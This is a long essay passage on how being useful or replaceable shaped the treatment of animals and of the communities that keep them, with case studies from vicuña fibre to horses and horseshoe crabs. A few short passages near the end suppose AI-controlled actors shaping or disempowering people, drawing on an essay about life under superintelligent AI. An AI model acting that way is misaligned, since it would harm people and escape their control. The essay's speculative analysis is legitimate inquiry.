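Peruvian communities elect a president who can decide how to spend communal money. In Lucanas, members must work in the vicuña roundup without pay, while outsiders can earn about $20 a day. Andrea Barrientos, a 75-year-old subsistence farmer, told Rochabrun that she resented not being paid, though she loved seeing the vicuñas run.

The village's leaders said in 2012 that fibre income paid for education, tractors, the church, a stadium and food supplements for the elderly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 study, because someone who gets no wages and never uses the stadium could reasonably say the trade had done nothing for them. Neither account is evidence that the leaders stole money, but members who see no payments can't easily tell whether the leaders spent the money well.

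Loro Piana's Peru manager, Eliphas Coeli, told officials in April 2024 that the company pays into a bank account and that "the distribution of that payment is beyond our control". According to Bloomberg's *Peru* (2024), the country's top wildlife regulator agreed that redistribution was the community's job, but said the country needed ways to ensure it was done correctly. Each party could hold another responsible, because the company had paid the community, the community had followed its own rules, and the state had no role in a private contract.

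### After the investigation

In March 2024 Robert Garcia, a Peruvian-born member of the US Congress, wrote to Loro Piana to demand answers. According to Robb Report's *A U.S. Lawmaker Is Accusing Loro Piana of Exploiting Peruvian Workers* (2024), the company replied that it pays $300–400 a kilo and had paid Peruvian suppliers nearly $20 million in ten years. It said that Lucanas supplied only 4% of the fibre the company bought in Peru and received up to several hundred thousand dollars a year on average.

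These figures are hard to reconcile. Twenty million dollars over ten years is $2 million a year, and 4% of that is $80,000. The 4% may describe only a recent year, after the village's production had collapsed. The village president's figure of $280 a kilo for 2023 is also below the company's range. Loro Piana has since increased its supplier audits and begun working with local charities on health, education and infrastructure projects for up to 15 communities.

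Some other communities have strengthened their position. In October 2026 three associations from Tolconi, in the Arequipa region, pooled 1,525 kilos of fibre and auctioned it for more than 2.3 million soles, according to Correo's *Comuneros de Arequipa venden fibra de vicuña* (2026). Gestión's *Serfor* (2026) reports that they sold it as a single lot with a minimum price of $450 a kilo. That price is 60% higher than what Lucanas got in 2023, though the comparison is unfair if the Tolconi fibre was cleaner.

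Loro Piana was the buyer again. At the minimum price, the lot would have cost about $686,000, or 2.3 million soles at about 3.35 soles to the dollar. If the actual exchange rate was close to that, bidding raised the price little, and the sellers gained mainly by pooling their fibre and refusing to sell below a set price.

A community company in Pampacolca, also in Arequipa, opened its own premises in July 2026 to clean and sort fibre, and plans to make garments by hand (Correo, *Arequipa*, 2026). Given the 2017 prices, basic cleaning won't raise its income much, but garments might if the company can find buyers.

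### Zimbabwe's district councils

Zimbabwe's CAMPFIRE programme began in 1989 so that people on communal land could earn money from wildlife, mostly by selling hunts to foreign clients. But the government gave rural district councils the legal right to sell hunts. A council signed the contract with the safari operator, received the fees and decided when to pass money on to the wards, the smaller areas where the animals lived.

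Under CAMPFIRE's guidelines, at least half the income was supposed to go to the wards, and the council could keep up to 35% for managing wildlife and another 15% as a levy. Between 1989 and 2006 the programme earned roughly $30 million. A little over half reached local communities, so on average councils roughly followed the guidelines.

Some of that money paid for real work, such as counting animals and supervising hunts. But a council short of tax revenue had a reason to spend it on other things, and the villagers had no enforceable contract with the operator. Late payment could be as harmful as underpayment, particularly during Zimbabwe's hyperinflation, when money lost value within weeks.

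Under new guidelines in 2007, the wards' share rose slightly to 55%, and operators were to pay it directly into the wards' bank accounts. Councils could keep 41%, and 4% went to the national CAMPFIRE association. Direct payment was the more important reform, because a council can't delay or divert money it never receives. However, direct payment doesn't stop a ward committee from misusing the money, and the council still holds the legal right to sell the hunts.

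### Gains for richer households in Tanzania

In Tanzania's Wildlife Management Areas, several villages set aside land and form an association, which makes agreements with tourism and hunting companies. The central government regulates the hunting and keeps part of the fees. The villages therefore share control with each other and with the state.

Pailler and colleagues' comparison covered these areas and two other forms of community management. Household food security improved significantly more where communities managed natural resources, but wealth and child health generally didn't differ. Richer households benefited more than poorer ones. No form of management consistently did better than the others.

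The food result is good news, and benefits seemed to grow with a scheme's age, so early evaluations may be too pessimistic. But an average gain can hide elite capture within a village. The study doesn't establish why richer households did better. They may have controlled the committees, or they may have been better placed to get lodge jobs and less exposed to crop damage.

### South Africa's argument over who owns wildlife

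On 31 August 2026 South Africa published export quotas for hunting trophies. They allow up to 150 elephants a year, 11 black rhinos in each of 2026 and 2027, and 11 leopards in 2026, then 10 in 2027. Bool Smuts argues in an opinion piece, allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), that a series of technical decisions like this one is turning wildlife from a public trust into a private commercial asset, and that the winners are "privileged landowners and foreign trophy hunters".

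The quotas are weak evidence for this, because limits on trophy exports don't change who owns an animal. But they do affect how much the owner can earn from it, so Smuts is right that small administrative decisions can move a lot of money.

The wildlife industry argues that landowners also bear the costs, such as guards for their rhinos, and will switch to cattle if wildlife isn't profitable. On a private ranch, the person who pays for the guards also gets the income, which avoids the problem Zimbabwe had with its councils.

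This is a good argument for letting the landowner earn something. It doesn't settle how much the public should get in return, or what happens to people who own no land. A farm worker or a neighbouring village has no claim on a ranch's hunting income, however fairly the owner came by it. Private ownership keeps officials from taking the revenue partly because it gives all of it to the owner from the start.

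### Does capture matter if the animals survive?

A conservationist could reply that the aim was to save vicuñas, and Peru still has about 200,000. Their survival counts against any claim that unfair trade quickly destroys a species. Hunting bans and reserves protect vicuñas whatever Lucanas earns, and a company with a fenced herd has its own reasons to keep poachers out.

But where local people guard the animals for the income, unfair shares of it endanger the animals. According to Kasterine and Lichtenstein, the causes of vicuña poaching include small benefits, late payments, and the fact that communities that don't manage vicuñas get nothing.

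The objection fails completely if people are in the custodian's position. Loro Piana's fenced herd could thrive while the villagers outside the fence became poorer. A conservationist could call that a success, but anyone hoping that being useful will protect people would have to count the villagers' poverty as a failure.

### Which terms went with better shares

Selling together seems to help producers, but it can't bring in more buyers. Bolivia's communities sell all their fibre through one national association, yet they have only two major foreign buyers. The association holds a tender and passes the proceeds down to regional associations, communities and families. In Chile, most producers sell through a cooperative's tenders, and Kasterine and Lichtenstein note that the same Argentine company had won every one. A minimum price, as in Tolconi, is useful in a market like this because it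 doesn't depend on rival bids.

Exclusive rights help too, if the government can't easily give them to someone else. As of 2018, Bolivia was the only country that reserved the benefits of vicuñas for Andean communities. Peru had done the same until a single decree ended that arrangement. In Argentina, where the law didn't specify who held these rights, Loro Piana and another company produced 78% of the fibre in 2012.

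The clearest division of income is in Laguna Blanca, an Argentine cooperative. A fifth of the vicuña fibre goes to a provincial programme and a tenth to the owner of the land where the animals are captured. The 33 member families share the rest and knit it into garments to sell, but they earn very little from it. In 2012 their share was only 22 kilos, enough for about three scarves per family.

If one AI company bought most of the data on the marketplaces that Drago and Laine propose, the sellers would be in much the same position as Lucanas. They could improve their position by selling together, setting a minimum price and receiving the money directly. But an AI company might use the data it had already bought to reduce how much it needed the next year, whereas Loro Piana had to buy land and wait for vicuñas to breed before it had its own fibre.

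## Does a profitable animal have a good life?

Villagers can get a fair price for an animal's product while the animal lives badly. Revenue gives an owner a reason to look after whatever earns the money, which is sometimes a healthy living animal but can also be a skin, a gland or six weeks of growth. *Defining a Farmed Animal* cites an estimate that the trade in donkey hides, the raw material for a Chinese medicine called ejiao, kills four to six million donkeys a year. Someone raising a donkey for its hide has much more reason to keep the skin intact than to treat a painful hoof.

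### Chickens and selective breeding

Being useful to people has increased the number of chickens more than that of any other bird. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, and people kill over 70 billion a year for meat. Chickens can live for several years, but broilers, the kind that farmers raise for meat, are usually killed at five or six weeks.

Owners have also changed the birds through selective breeding, choosing those with the most profitable traits as parents in each generation. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* dates the modern broiler industry from the "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition, launched in 1945. Breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial hybrids, and have since selected for fast growth, breast meat and efficient use of feed. In the 1950s a broiler took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight, about twice as long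 as now.

Some of the old strains survive, so researchers can measure what breeding did. Breast muscle makes up about 9% of a five-week-old bird from a line that has not been selectively bred since the 1950s, and nearly 18% of a modern one. According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, a 2005 strain grew more than five times as fast as a 1957 strain and needed half as much feed per kilo. In *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018) propose the broiler as a marker of how people have changed life on Earth, because it is so distinctive.

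Farms profit from broiler chickens that grow fast and from parent birds that reproduce well. The parents carry the same genes for rapid growth, which interferes with reproduction, so farms restrict their feed. Because they have enormous appetites, the parents are probably hungry for much of their lives, and their owners have no financial reason to change that.

Breeders select laying hens for eggs, in separate lines from meat chickens. Male chicks from the laying lines can't lay and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries in most countries kill them within about a day of hatching. A poultry company earns the same whether or not the junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, survives.

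### Bears and their bile

Bile farming seemed better for wild bears than hunting. Traditional medicine uses bear bile for fevers and liver disease, and hunters used to get it by killing the bear. In the 1970s North Korea developed a way to extract it from live captive bears, and China adopted the method in the early 1980s.

A 2019 study, *Metabolic derangements and reduced survival of bile-extracted Asiatic black bears*, estimated that up to 17,000 bears lived on farms in China, South Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar. Farmers drain the bears' bile daily, often for years, through a surgical opening into the gallbladder or a permanent catheter. Most of the bears live in small cages with poor food and no veterinary care. Rescuers have found infections at the extraction site, gallstones, abscesses, broken teeth and missing paws, which the bears probably lost in snares.

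*Formerly bile-farmed bears as a model of accelerated ageing* examined 42 bears rescued from farms in Vietnam, all but four of which had spent at least 12 years there. They were only 12 to 17 years old, but many had signs of early ageing, such as muscle loss, kidney disease and weak hearts. The study included only bears that survived until their rescue, so it may understate the harm.

These farmers did keep their bears alive for a long time, as owners who profit from a living animal are expected to. But a bear can produce bile even if it cannot walk properly. Some farmers may not even need their bears to live long. *Community attitudes towards bears, bear bile use, and bear conservation* reports that catching a wild bear is often cheaper than breeding one. In Laos the number of captive bears rose from 40 in 2008 to 122 in 2012, and high death rates at some farms suggest that the owners were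 replacing dead bears with wild ones.

Whether farming reduced the overall pressure on wild bears is as uncertain as the effect of legalising rhino horn, because cheap farmed bile may have created customers who later wanted wild bile. *Understanding why consumers in China switch between wild, farmed, and synthetic bear bile* doesn't settle this, but it notes that many buyers think wild bile works better and that illegal killing is still considered the worst threat to Asiatic black bears. This is a poor result after about 40 years of farming, which might have made hunting unnecessary.

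### South Africa's captive lions

A 2023 audit of 342 South African facilities found at least 7,838 captive lions, about a third of the estimated number left in the wild. *Ending Commercial Lion Farming in South Africa* estimates that the industry contributes R500 million ($42 million) a year to the economy, or roughly $4,900 per lion before costs.

An owner can earn money from the same lion several times. Tourists pay to stroke it as a cub and walk beside it as an adolescent. Later the owner can breed from it, sell it to a trophy hunter or sell its skeleton. Cubs used for petting have to tolerate strangers, so staff often take them from their mothers at one to three weeks old and rear them by hand. Some are then handled for up to eight hours a day, researchers report in allAfrica's *South Africa's Lion Petting Industry* (2026).

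Those researchers belong to the team that produced *Taking Stock* (De Waal, Klarmann and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of the lions' conditions. The team sent observers to 34 tourist venues as ordinary paying visitors and scored each venue from 0 to 4 on ten aspects of welfare, including space, diet and shelter. Nineteen venues scored between 16 and 25 out of 40, and none scored above 35. Hygiene had the highest average, 3.0, perhaps partly because visitors notice dirt. Animal management, which included veterinary care and the early removal of cubs, averaged only 1.1.

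Blood Lions' *Taking Stock* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a lioness in Gauteng province who had worn a bare path along her fence by pacing. Her enclosure of about 300 square metres met Gauteng's legal minimum of 120 square metres per lion. Another province, Mpumalanga, requires 10,000.

Blood Lions and World Animal Protection, which carried out the study, both campaign against the industry. Observers visited each venue once, and where conditions varied, the scorers gave more weight to the worst. But most lion farms are closed to tourists, and conditions there may be worse. South Africa's official animal welfare inspectors visited 127 facilities in 2022 and issued 49 warnings. At one farm, inspectors found more than 30 lions in spaces meant for two, and some had lost almost all their fur to mange (National Geographic's *Sick neglected lions found at captive breeding facility in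 South Africa*).

The lions were even worse off after one source of income disappeared. In January 2016 the United States, whose hunters had bought more than half of the trophies, suspended imports of trophies from captive-bred lions. Williams and 't Sas-Rolfes (2019), in *Born captive*, surveyed 117 lion facilities and found that the average price of an adult male fell by 42% between 2015 and 2017. Of the 86 facilities that described how they were adapting, 63% had cut back breeding, 30% had turned to the bone trade and 26% had killed lions. One owner was culling lions with "bad genes". Another said the farm had sold bones only from hunted lions before the suspension, but then had to "eliminate lions" to make room and pay for the others.

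Williams and 't Sas-Rolfes suspect that efforts to protect tigers helped to start the trade in lion skeletons. China banned its domestic trade in tiger bone in 1993, and in 2007 CITES members decided that nobody should breed tigers for trade in their parts. South Africa began exporting lion bones in 2008 and had exported more than 6,000 skeletons by 2016. Asian producers of medicinal wine used the bones in place of tiger bones. The dates alone don't prove that the tiger measures helped to start this trade.

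Breeders say that captive lions reduce the pressure on wild ones. Williams and 't Sas-Rolfes consider this plausible but unproven. De Waal and colleagues find little or no evidence that the farms help conservation, and point out that South Africa has plenty of wild lions for restocking and little safe land where captive ones could be released. South Africa's wild lion population is stable, but we don't know how it would have fared without the farms.

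### The unfinished closure

South Africa's government announced in May 2021 that it would end the commercial captive lion industry. More than five years later, the industry was still legal and largely operating, as Bega (2026) reports in *SA’s captive lion industry remains legal despite years of promises*. The environment department has given no date for completing the phase-out, according to *Canned lion hunting phase-out drags on* (Schultz, 2026).

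The first legal step would be a notice banning new captive breeding facilities. The upper house of parliament approved it by March 2026 (Press Portal's *Victory for Animal Welfare* (2026)), but by early November the environment minister, David Maynier, still hadn't signed it. Dion George, who held the post two ministers before Maynier, blames "fear" and threatens to support a British campaign against trophy imports unless the industry closes (allAfrica's *The Honeybadger's Revenge* (2026)).

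Even a signed notice would leave the existing farms open. Mpumalanga went further in February 2026 and announced that it would phase out its captive lion facilities, but most of the industry is in other provinces. A new import ban could put pressure on those farms. Judging by what happened in 2016, it could also lead owners to kill lions they could no longer sell, unless the government had somewhere to put them and money to feed them.

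### Tiger farms

Closing the lion farms might also encourage their owners to keep more tigers. De Waal and colleagues counted 206 tigers at 20 of the 34 venues, including 69 cubs that tourists could handle. The cubs' enclosures were mostly bare ground. Provincial rules generally set minimum enclosure sizes for lions but not for other big cats.

Asia's tiger farms are much larger. Williams and 't Sas-Rolfes describe China's captive tiger industry as similar in scale to South Africa's lion industry, which has thousands of animals. The Chinese farms earn money from visitors, and critics have long accused them of supplying bone for tonic wine.

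These farms don't seem to have helped wild tigers. China has thousands of captive tigers but probably no more than about a hundred wild ones, while India has no commercial tiger farms and more than 3,000 wild tigers. The comparison shows that a country can have many captive tigers and still have few wild ones. It doesn't show that farming harmed China's wild tigers, because they were already very rare when the farms opened.

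### Crocodiles in rivers and on farms

The saltwater crocodile is a harder case, because the skin trade may have made Australian landholders more tolerant of wild crocodiles. But most of the skins come from crocodiles that live on farms.

Luxury brands pay most for crocodile belly skins without scars, but crocodiles bite each other. *Wildlife Farms, Stigma and Harm* quotes an academic who had studied sea turtle farms, where stressed turtles were "biting each other all the time". A crocodile farmer can reduce bites by giving the animals much more space or by penning each one alone, and separate pens take less land. Many farms use them in the months before slaughter. The owner has a strong reason to prevent wounds and infections, but does so by leaving the crocodile little room to move.

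Solitude may trouble a crocodile less than it troubles a lion, since large male crocodiles defend territories. But people could reasonably disagree about whether the trade is good for crocodiles, depending on whether they look at the number in the rivers or the conditions in the pens.

### When better treatment pays

An owner interested only in profit improves an animal's treatment as long as the next improvement brings in more than it costs. If w is the quality of treatment, y(w) the income and k(w) the cost of the treatment, the owner continues while

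**y′(w) > k′(w)**

and stops when the two are equal. Income and welfare therefore rise together only up to that point. Beyond it, the owner loses money on any further improvement, however much the animals would gain.

Treating animals well can reduce their owner's profit even if it makes each animal more productive. Suppose an owner keeps 20,000 chickens in a shed and makes a profit of 50 cents on each, for a total of $10,000. With only 15,000 chickens, each would have more space, stay healthier and bring in 60 cents, but the total profit would fall to $9,000.

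Profitable animals fare best when their owners need them healthy for years and can't easily replace them. A vicuña that dies of stress or injury in a roundup will never grow another fleece, so the community that shears it has a reason to handle it carefully. The community has less reason to prevent fear that does no lasting damage. Mountain gorilla parks typically allow one group of about eight tourists to spend an hour a day with each habituated group, partly because gorillas can catch human respiratory diseases. The limit protects future income and keeps permits scarce enough to be expensive. The gorillas also benefit because tourists pay to see them behave naturally, which they do best when people mostly leave them alone.

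Buyers can also pay for welfare directly. Entry prices at South Africa's lion venues give some evidence of this. De Waal and colleagues combined their welfare measures into a single score, which averaged 9.4 at venues charging under R100, 12.5 at R100–250 and 15.6 at R250–500, but rose no further above R500. On a similar score that excluded tourist activities, venues that didn't let visitors touch lions averaged 13.0, and those that did averaged 9.4.

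This is weak evidence that visitors were paying for welfare. Only 27 venues disclosed a price, and three of those charged under R100. Expensive venues may attract people who want a larger, quieter park, which also suits lions. Tourists also find it hard to judge an animal's condition, especially when a business that breeds cubs calls itself a sanctuary.

In World Animal Protection's *New international poll*, 70% of respondents in four tourist markets said lion farming would put them off visiting a country. Even if they did stay away, much of the loss would fall on safari lodges and hotels that have no captive lions. The farm owner would bear only part of it, and so would have too little reason to change.

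### What people might be kept for

An AI-controlled actor that earned money from people's judgement would have a reason to keep that judgement sharp, but not necessarily to give them leisure, company or a say over their lives. It could also shape people to suit its needs by choosing what to teach and whom to reward. This would be closer to hand-rearing lion cubs than to breeding broiler chickens, because training can change an individual within months, while breeding takes generations.

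*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about life under superintelligent AI, suggests that people might be better off if they weren't useful. It argues that farmed animals suffer as a side effect of the processes that extract value from them. AIs with no use for people would lack that motive to treat them badly, and could keep them comfortable using few resources.

The essay acknowledges that this requires AIs to care about human welfare at least slightly. AIs that didn't care at all would have no reason to keep unprofitable people alive. But if AIs did care a little, making people profitable could give them a reason to treat people worse.

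## What happened to animals once something replaced them?

American farms and cities depended on horses in 1910 but had very little work for them by 1960. Government agencies counted the animals for most of that time, so horses are probably the best-documented case of a group that stopped being economically indispensable.

### How long the horses lasted

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made horses more useful. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, and people responded by shipping more goods. Railways did eliminate some of the horses' work, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English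 transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did. Cities switched first. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the United States had about 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925. Farm horses and mules peaked later, at 26.7 million in 1918. The first petrol tractors could plough but were too big to drive between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could work between the rows appeared in 1924, and from 1932 rubber tyres let tractors take over hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

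The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractor power with animal counts mostly from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | about 3 million | 97% |

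The decline sped up. Numbers fell by about 3% a year from 1920 to 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958.

Tractors replaced horses slowly at first, partly because horses got cheaper. The real price of a horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Tractors also freed land that had grown horse feed, which helped push down the price of hay. So for a while, tractors made horses cheaper to buy and to keep. Workers who accept lower wages to compete with software might delay their replacement in the same way, but at their own expense.

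Some economists argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, meaning that even a worker who is worse at everything should do whatever they are least bad at. The essay on horse employment shows why this didn't save horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul 10 ton-miles and the horse only 5, so the horse should plough. If it ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if the farmer earns less from that extra hauling than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Comparative advantage affects only the income side of the keep-or-replace rule.

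### What happened to the surplus horses

Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million horses and mules between 1940 and 1958, mostly for dog and cat food, according to Csorba's yearly figures. The number of horses and mules on farms fell by about 11.4 million over the same period. Uninspected slaughter may account for some of the difference, but much of the decline seems to have come from animals that died and were not replaced.

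To explain why breeders stopped replacing horses, Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a colt to the age of three. When the price fell relative to the cost, buying a horse became cheaper than raising one, and the breeding rate fell almost in step. An AI-controlled actor deciding whether to pay for raising children would make a similar comparison.

Affection may have helped the older animals. Olmstead and Rhode point out that many farmers kept their horses after buying a tractor, and that the number slaughtered in 1940 was only 6% of that year's fall in the horse population. By 1956 the figure was 49%. Farmers probably hadn't become much less fond of horses in 16 years, so affection can't fully explain the low figure in 1940. Farmers could often still sell an unwanted horse to somebody who would work it. Later there were fewer such buyers, and the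 pet food industry was paying for horses.

Still, many horses lived on after there was little work left for them. In a 1956 survey, two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules used them for fewer than ten days in the year.

Horse numbers later recovered because people wanted to ride. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point to the 1970s. By January 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, mules and other equines, nearly all of them for recreation. About 3.2 million of them lived on farms, 12% of the number on farms in 1918. A tractor can't replace a horse in a race or a riding lesson, since the customer is paying for a horse. But that market depended on people who liked horses and had money to spare, and it supports far fewer animals than farming did.

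### Leontief's comparison

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had in farming. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that computers were starting to take over mental work, as earlier machines had taken over physical work.

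He also used horses to show how productivity statistics can mislead. In Leontief (1979), *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, the harvest stays constant while tractors replace horses. Harvest per tractor falls as farmers add tractors, and harvest per horse rises as they get rid of horses. The remaining horses therefore appear more productive even as they are being replaced. Rising output per worker is likewise poor evidence that workers are secure.

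Leontief's forecast has failed so far. US unemployment topped 10% in 1982 and has mostly stayed far below that since, and median real wages haven't fallen. But a forecast that machines would replace horses would also have looked wrong for most of the nineteenth century, so this record is only weak evidence about the effects of a technology that can do most of what people do.

In the best-known reply, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people want some services from other people, such as coaching, counselling and a bartender's company, and that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. The paper's claim that humans were better than machines at coming up with useful new ideas in most fields has held up poorly, but the points about ownership and politics don't depend on it.

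Retraining, another common reply, works only while there is some other job that machines can't do more cheaply. Horses changed jobs too, moving from long-distance coaches to station deliveries when the railways came.

Horses would still have been replaced at the plough if they had owned capital and could vote, but wealth and votes might have changed what happened to them afterwards, which is the more important question here. Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge that ownership is very uneven, and cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a society usually owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Their model for spreading ownership is Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014, a welcome sum but not enough to live on.

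### Bees on a coffee farm

Animals can also stop being useful because their job disappears, even if nothing replaces them. This happened to wild bees at Finca Santa Fe, a 1,065-hectare coffee farm in Costa Rica.

Ricketts, Daily and colleagues (2004), in *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production*, pollinated some coffee branches by hand and left others to the bees. Within about 800 metres of forest, hand pollination made no improvement, so the bees were already doing enough. At around 1,500 metres it raised the yield by 20.8%. Two patches of forest, covering 157 hectares in total, supplied bees to 480 hectares of coffee that had no other large patch nearby. The extra crop there was 3.7 fanegas a hectare (a fanega is 200 litres of berries), and each fanega earned $34.75 after harvest costs:

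480 × 3.7 × $34.75 ≈ $62,000 a year

That was about 7% of the farm's income. Ricketts and colleagues concluded that conservation could benefit both wildlife and farming.

Soon afterwards the farm cleared its coffee and planted pineapple, which doesn't need pollinators. The ecologist Douglas McCauley told the story in *Nature* in 2006 and blamed the switch on a slump in coffee prices. Biopolitical's *Value of nature* (2006) quotes his conclusion that the bees' value had dropped "from $60,000 per year to zero". *Coffee Farming Families and Fair Trade in Costa Rica* describes other farmers reacting in the same way, tearing out coffee trees and planting crops such as pineapple, a step that had been unthinkable fifteen years earlier.

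"Zero" is probably too low, because other coffee farms bordered the same forest. More importantly, the bees may have been worth $62,000 to Finca Santa Fe, but the farm didn't own the forest and paid its owners nothing, so the bees' value gave those owners no reason to keep it, before or after the farm switched to pineapples.

Even if the farm had paid the full $62,000, that might not have been enough. The owners would have received about $395 a hectare, which is more than the $151 that beef cattle earned in the region. But sugar cane earned $825, so the payment would have been too low to compete with it on land suitable for growing cane.

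McCauley argued that conservationists should defend nature for its own sake. Three letters in *Nature*, listed in the University of Minnesota course readings *Selling Out on Nature*, disagreed. The title of Robert Costanza's letter suggests that people can value ecosystems "without commodifying them". Marvier and colleagues warned that the poorest people may come to see nature as an economic rival. Reid, Mooney and colleagues (2006) replied that conservation had historically relied on nature's intrinsic value and that this had been "manifestly insufficient", especially in poor regions where people's need to survive often comes first.

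Biopolitical's *The Sistine Chapel and threatened ecosystems* (2006) recounts McCauley's reply that the roof of the Sistine Chapel also keeps out the rain. His point was that nobody would base the case for preserving it on that. Reid and colleagues may well be right that appeals to intrinsic value have often failed, but that doesn't make the income from the bees more reliable, and a forest could easily be protected by neither its intrinsic value nor its income.

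### Why substitutes are often cheaper

The economist R. David Simpson thinks that wild animals and plants will usually lose in competition with substitutes. In *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, he argues that nature's services are most valuable where many people live or farm, which is also where land is most expensive. People who need clean water or pollination there will often find it cheaper to build a treatment plant or rent a beehive than to leave the land wild.

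California's almond growers pay about $450 an acre to rent honeybees, on land that can sell for $25,000 an acre or more. Trucks take the hives away after the bloom, but wild bees would need land to live on all year. Simpson calculates that even under very generous assumptions, a grower would set aside at most about an eighth of the land for wild bees.

One large almond company, which spent $10 million a year on hives, tried a native species, the blue orchard bee. It enclosed eight hectares in netting, planted the bees' favourite flowers, controlled the mice and toads that eat the bees, and started breeding a strain that wouldn't stray. Simpson asks whether this was conservation or a new kind of livestock. The company gave up in 2018, after eight years.

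A service can also be essential while each supplier of it is easy to replace. In the early 1990s the drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's biodiversity institute $1 million up front for access to its samples. The institute's director expected such deals to earn the country more than coffee, which brought in $300 million a year. They never came close, and Merck gave the collection away in 2011. If millions of unstudied species might contain a new drug, no particular forest is worth much to a drug company, because it can search another.

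This matters for people because AI firms could need human judgement without needing any particular person. If a firm needed the judgement of 10,000 people and could choose them from eight billion, it would have little reason to treat those 10,000 well and no commercial reason to support anyone else.

Simpson's argument is mostly about expensive land. The forest at Finca Santa Fe was worth more to the coffee farm than cattle would have earned on the same land, so a natural service can sometimes be worth more than the land's alternative use, at least until the farm changes crops.

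### Horseshoe crabs

Drug companies were still replacing horseshoe crabs in 2026. The crabs' blood clots when it touches endotoxins, fragments of bacteria that can cause fever or fatal shock if they get into a patient's bloodstream, so manufacturers use an extract of it to test injectable drugs and implants. The crab test had itself replaced one on rabbits, which needed a new animal every time, according to The Scientist's *From LAL to Recombinant Cascade Reagents*.

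Companies catch horseshoe crabs off the US east coast, drain about a third of their blood and put them back. Xander Balwit's essay in The Latecomer says they do this to 500,000 crabs a year and that up to 30% die, which would be up to 150,000 deaths. This is gentler than the earlier trade, which ground up crabs by the million for fertilizer until the 1970s.

It's hard to tell what bleeding has done to the horseshoe crab population, because fishermen also take hundreds of thousands of crabs a year as bait and the crabs have lost spawning beaches. But being essential to medicine didn't bring the crabs strict protection, and it helped companies keep using them. Fishery managers have limited the bait catch since around 2000 but set no quota on crabs caught for blood.

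A synthetic version of the test went on sale in 2003. It uses a protein that scientists make in cell cultures from a copy of a crab gene. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for American medicines, published a full chapter on such tests only in November 2024, announcing it in *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption* (2024). The chapter took effect in May 2025, and a revised guideline followed in February 2026. According to bioMérieux's *USP Updates Chapter 〈1085〉*, the guideline replaces "lysates", the name for the crab extract, with "reagents" so that it covers synthetic reagents too.

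Miller (2026) confirms in *Looking Back At USP <86>* that the old crab-based test remains acceptable. A company with an approved crab-based test therefore doesn't have to switch, and checking a new test for an existing drug costs money. Regulation has kept the crabs in demand for more than 20 years after a substitute went on sale, but this hasn't benefited them, because they are bled to meet that demand. Full replacement would end the bleeding, though the crabs would lose the only industry that needs them alive, and fishermen would still want them for bait.

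### Working elephants

Thailand's government banned commercial logging in January 1989, after floods that people blamed on deforestation, and elephants that had dragged timber out of the forest lost that work almost at once. An elephant can live for 60 years and eats well over 100 kilos of food a day, so its owner had to find other income quickly.

Some elephant owners turned to illegal logging. Others walked their elephants into Bangkok and other cities and sold passers-by fruit to feed them. Many elephants ended up in tourist camps, giving rides and performing in shows. When Myanmar's government cut back logging in the 2010s, the state timber company also moved some of its elephants into tourism.

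Tourism fed elephants that might otherwise have gone hungry, but many spent long hours in chains, and trainers often used harsh methods to make them safe around visitors. The income stopped when the camps closed in 2020, and owners in northern Thailand walked more than a hundred elephants back to their home villages, where the animals could at least find grass.

### What helped afterwards

| Animal | Service | Substitute | Time to replacement | Fate |
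|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farm horses | Pulling ploughs and carts | Tractors and trucks | About 40 years from peak to near-disappearance | Numbers fell by almost 90%, then partly recovered through riding |
| Bees near Finca Santa Fe | Pollinating coffee | None; the farm switched to pineapple | A few years | Lost their value to the farm, which had never paid for their forest |
| Horseshoe crabs | Blood for safety tests | Synthetic protein | Over 20 years and unfinished | Companies still bleed them |
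| Thai elephants | Hauling timber | None; the law ended the work | Almost immediate | City streets, then tourist camps |

Horses and elephants benefited most from being put to a second use. In both cases the new customers were people who enjoyed being near the animals, so affection created the second use and also softened the loss of the first. Human workers could find a similar market in jobs where customers want a person to do the work, but only if those customers are other people with money to spend.

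The speed of replacement also made a large difference. A horse lives for about 25 years, and tractors took 40 or so to take over, so much of the decline in horses could come from breeders raising fewer foals. But most of the elephants that lost their work in 1989 had decades left to live. People are closer to the elephants, because if AI took over a profession in ten years, most of its members would still be alive and would need something to live on.

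## How long could people stay indispensable to AI-run firms and states?

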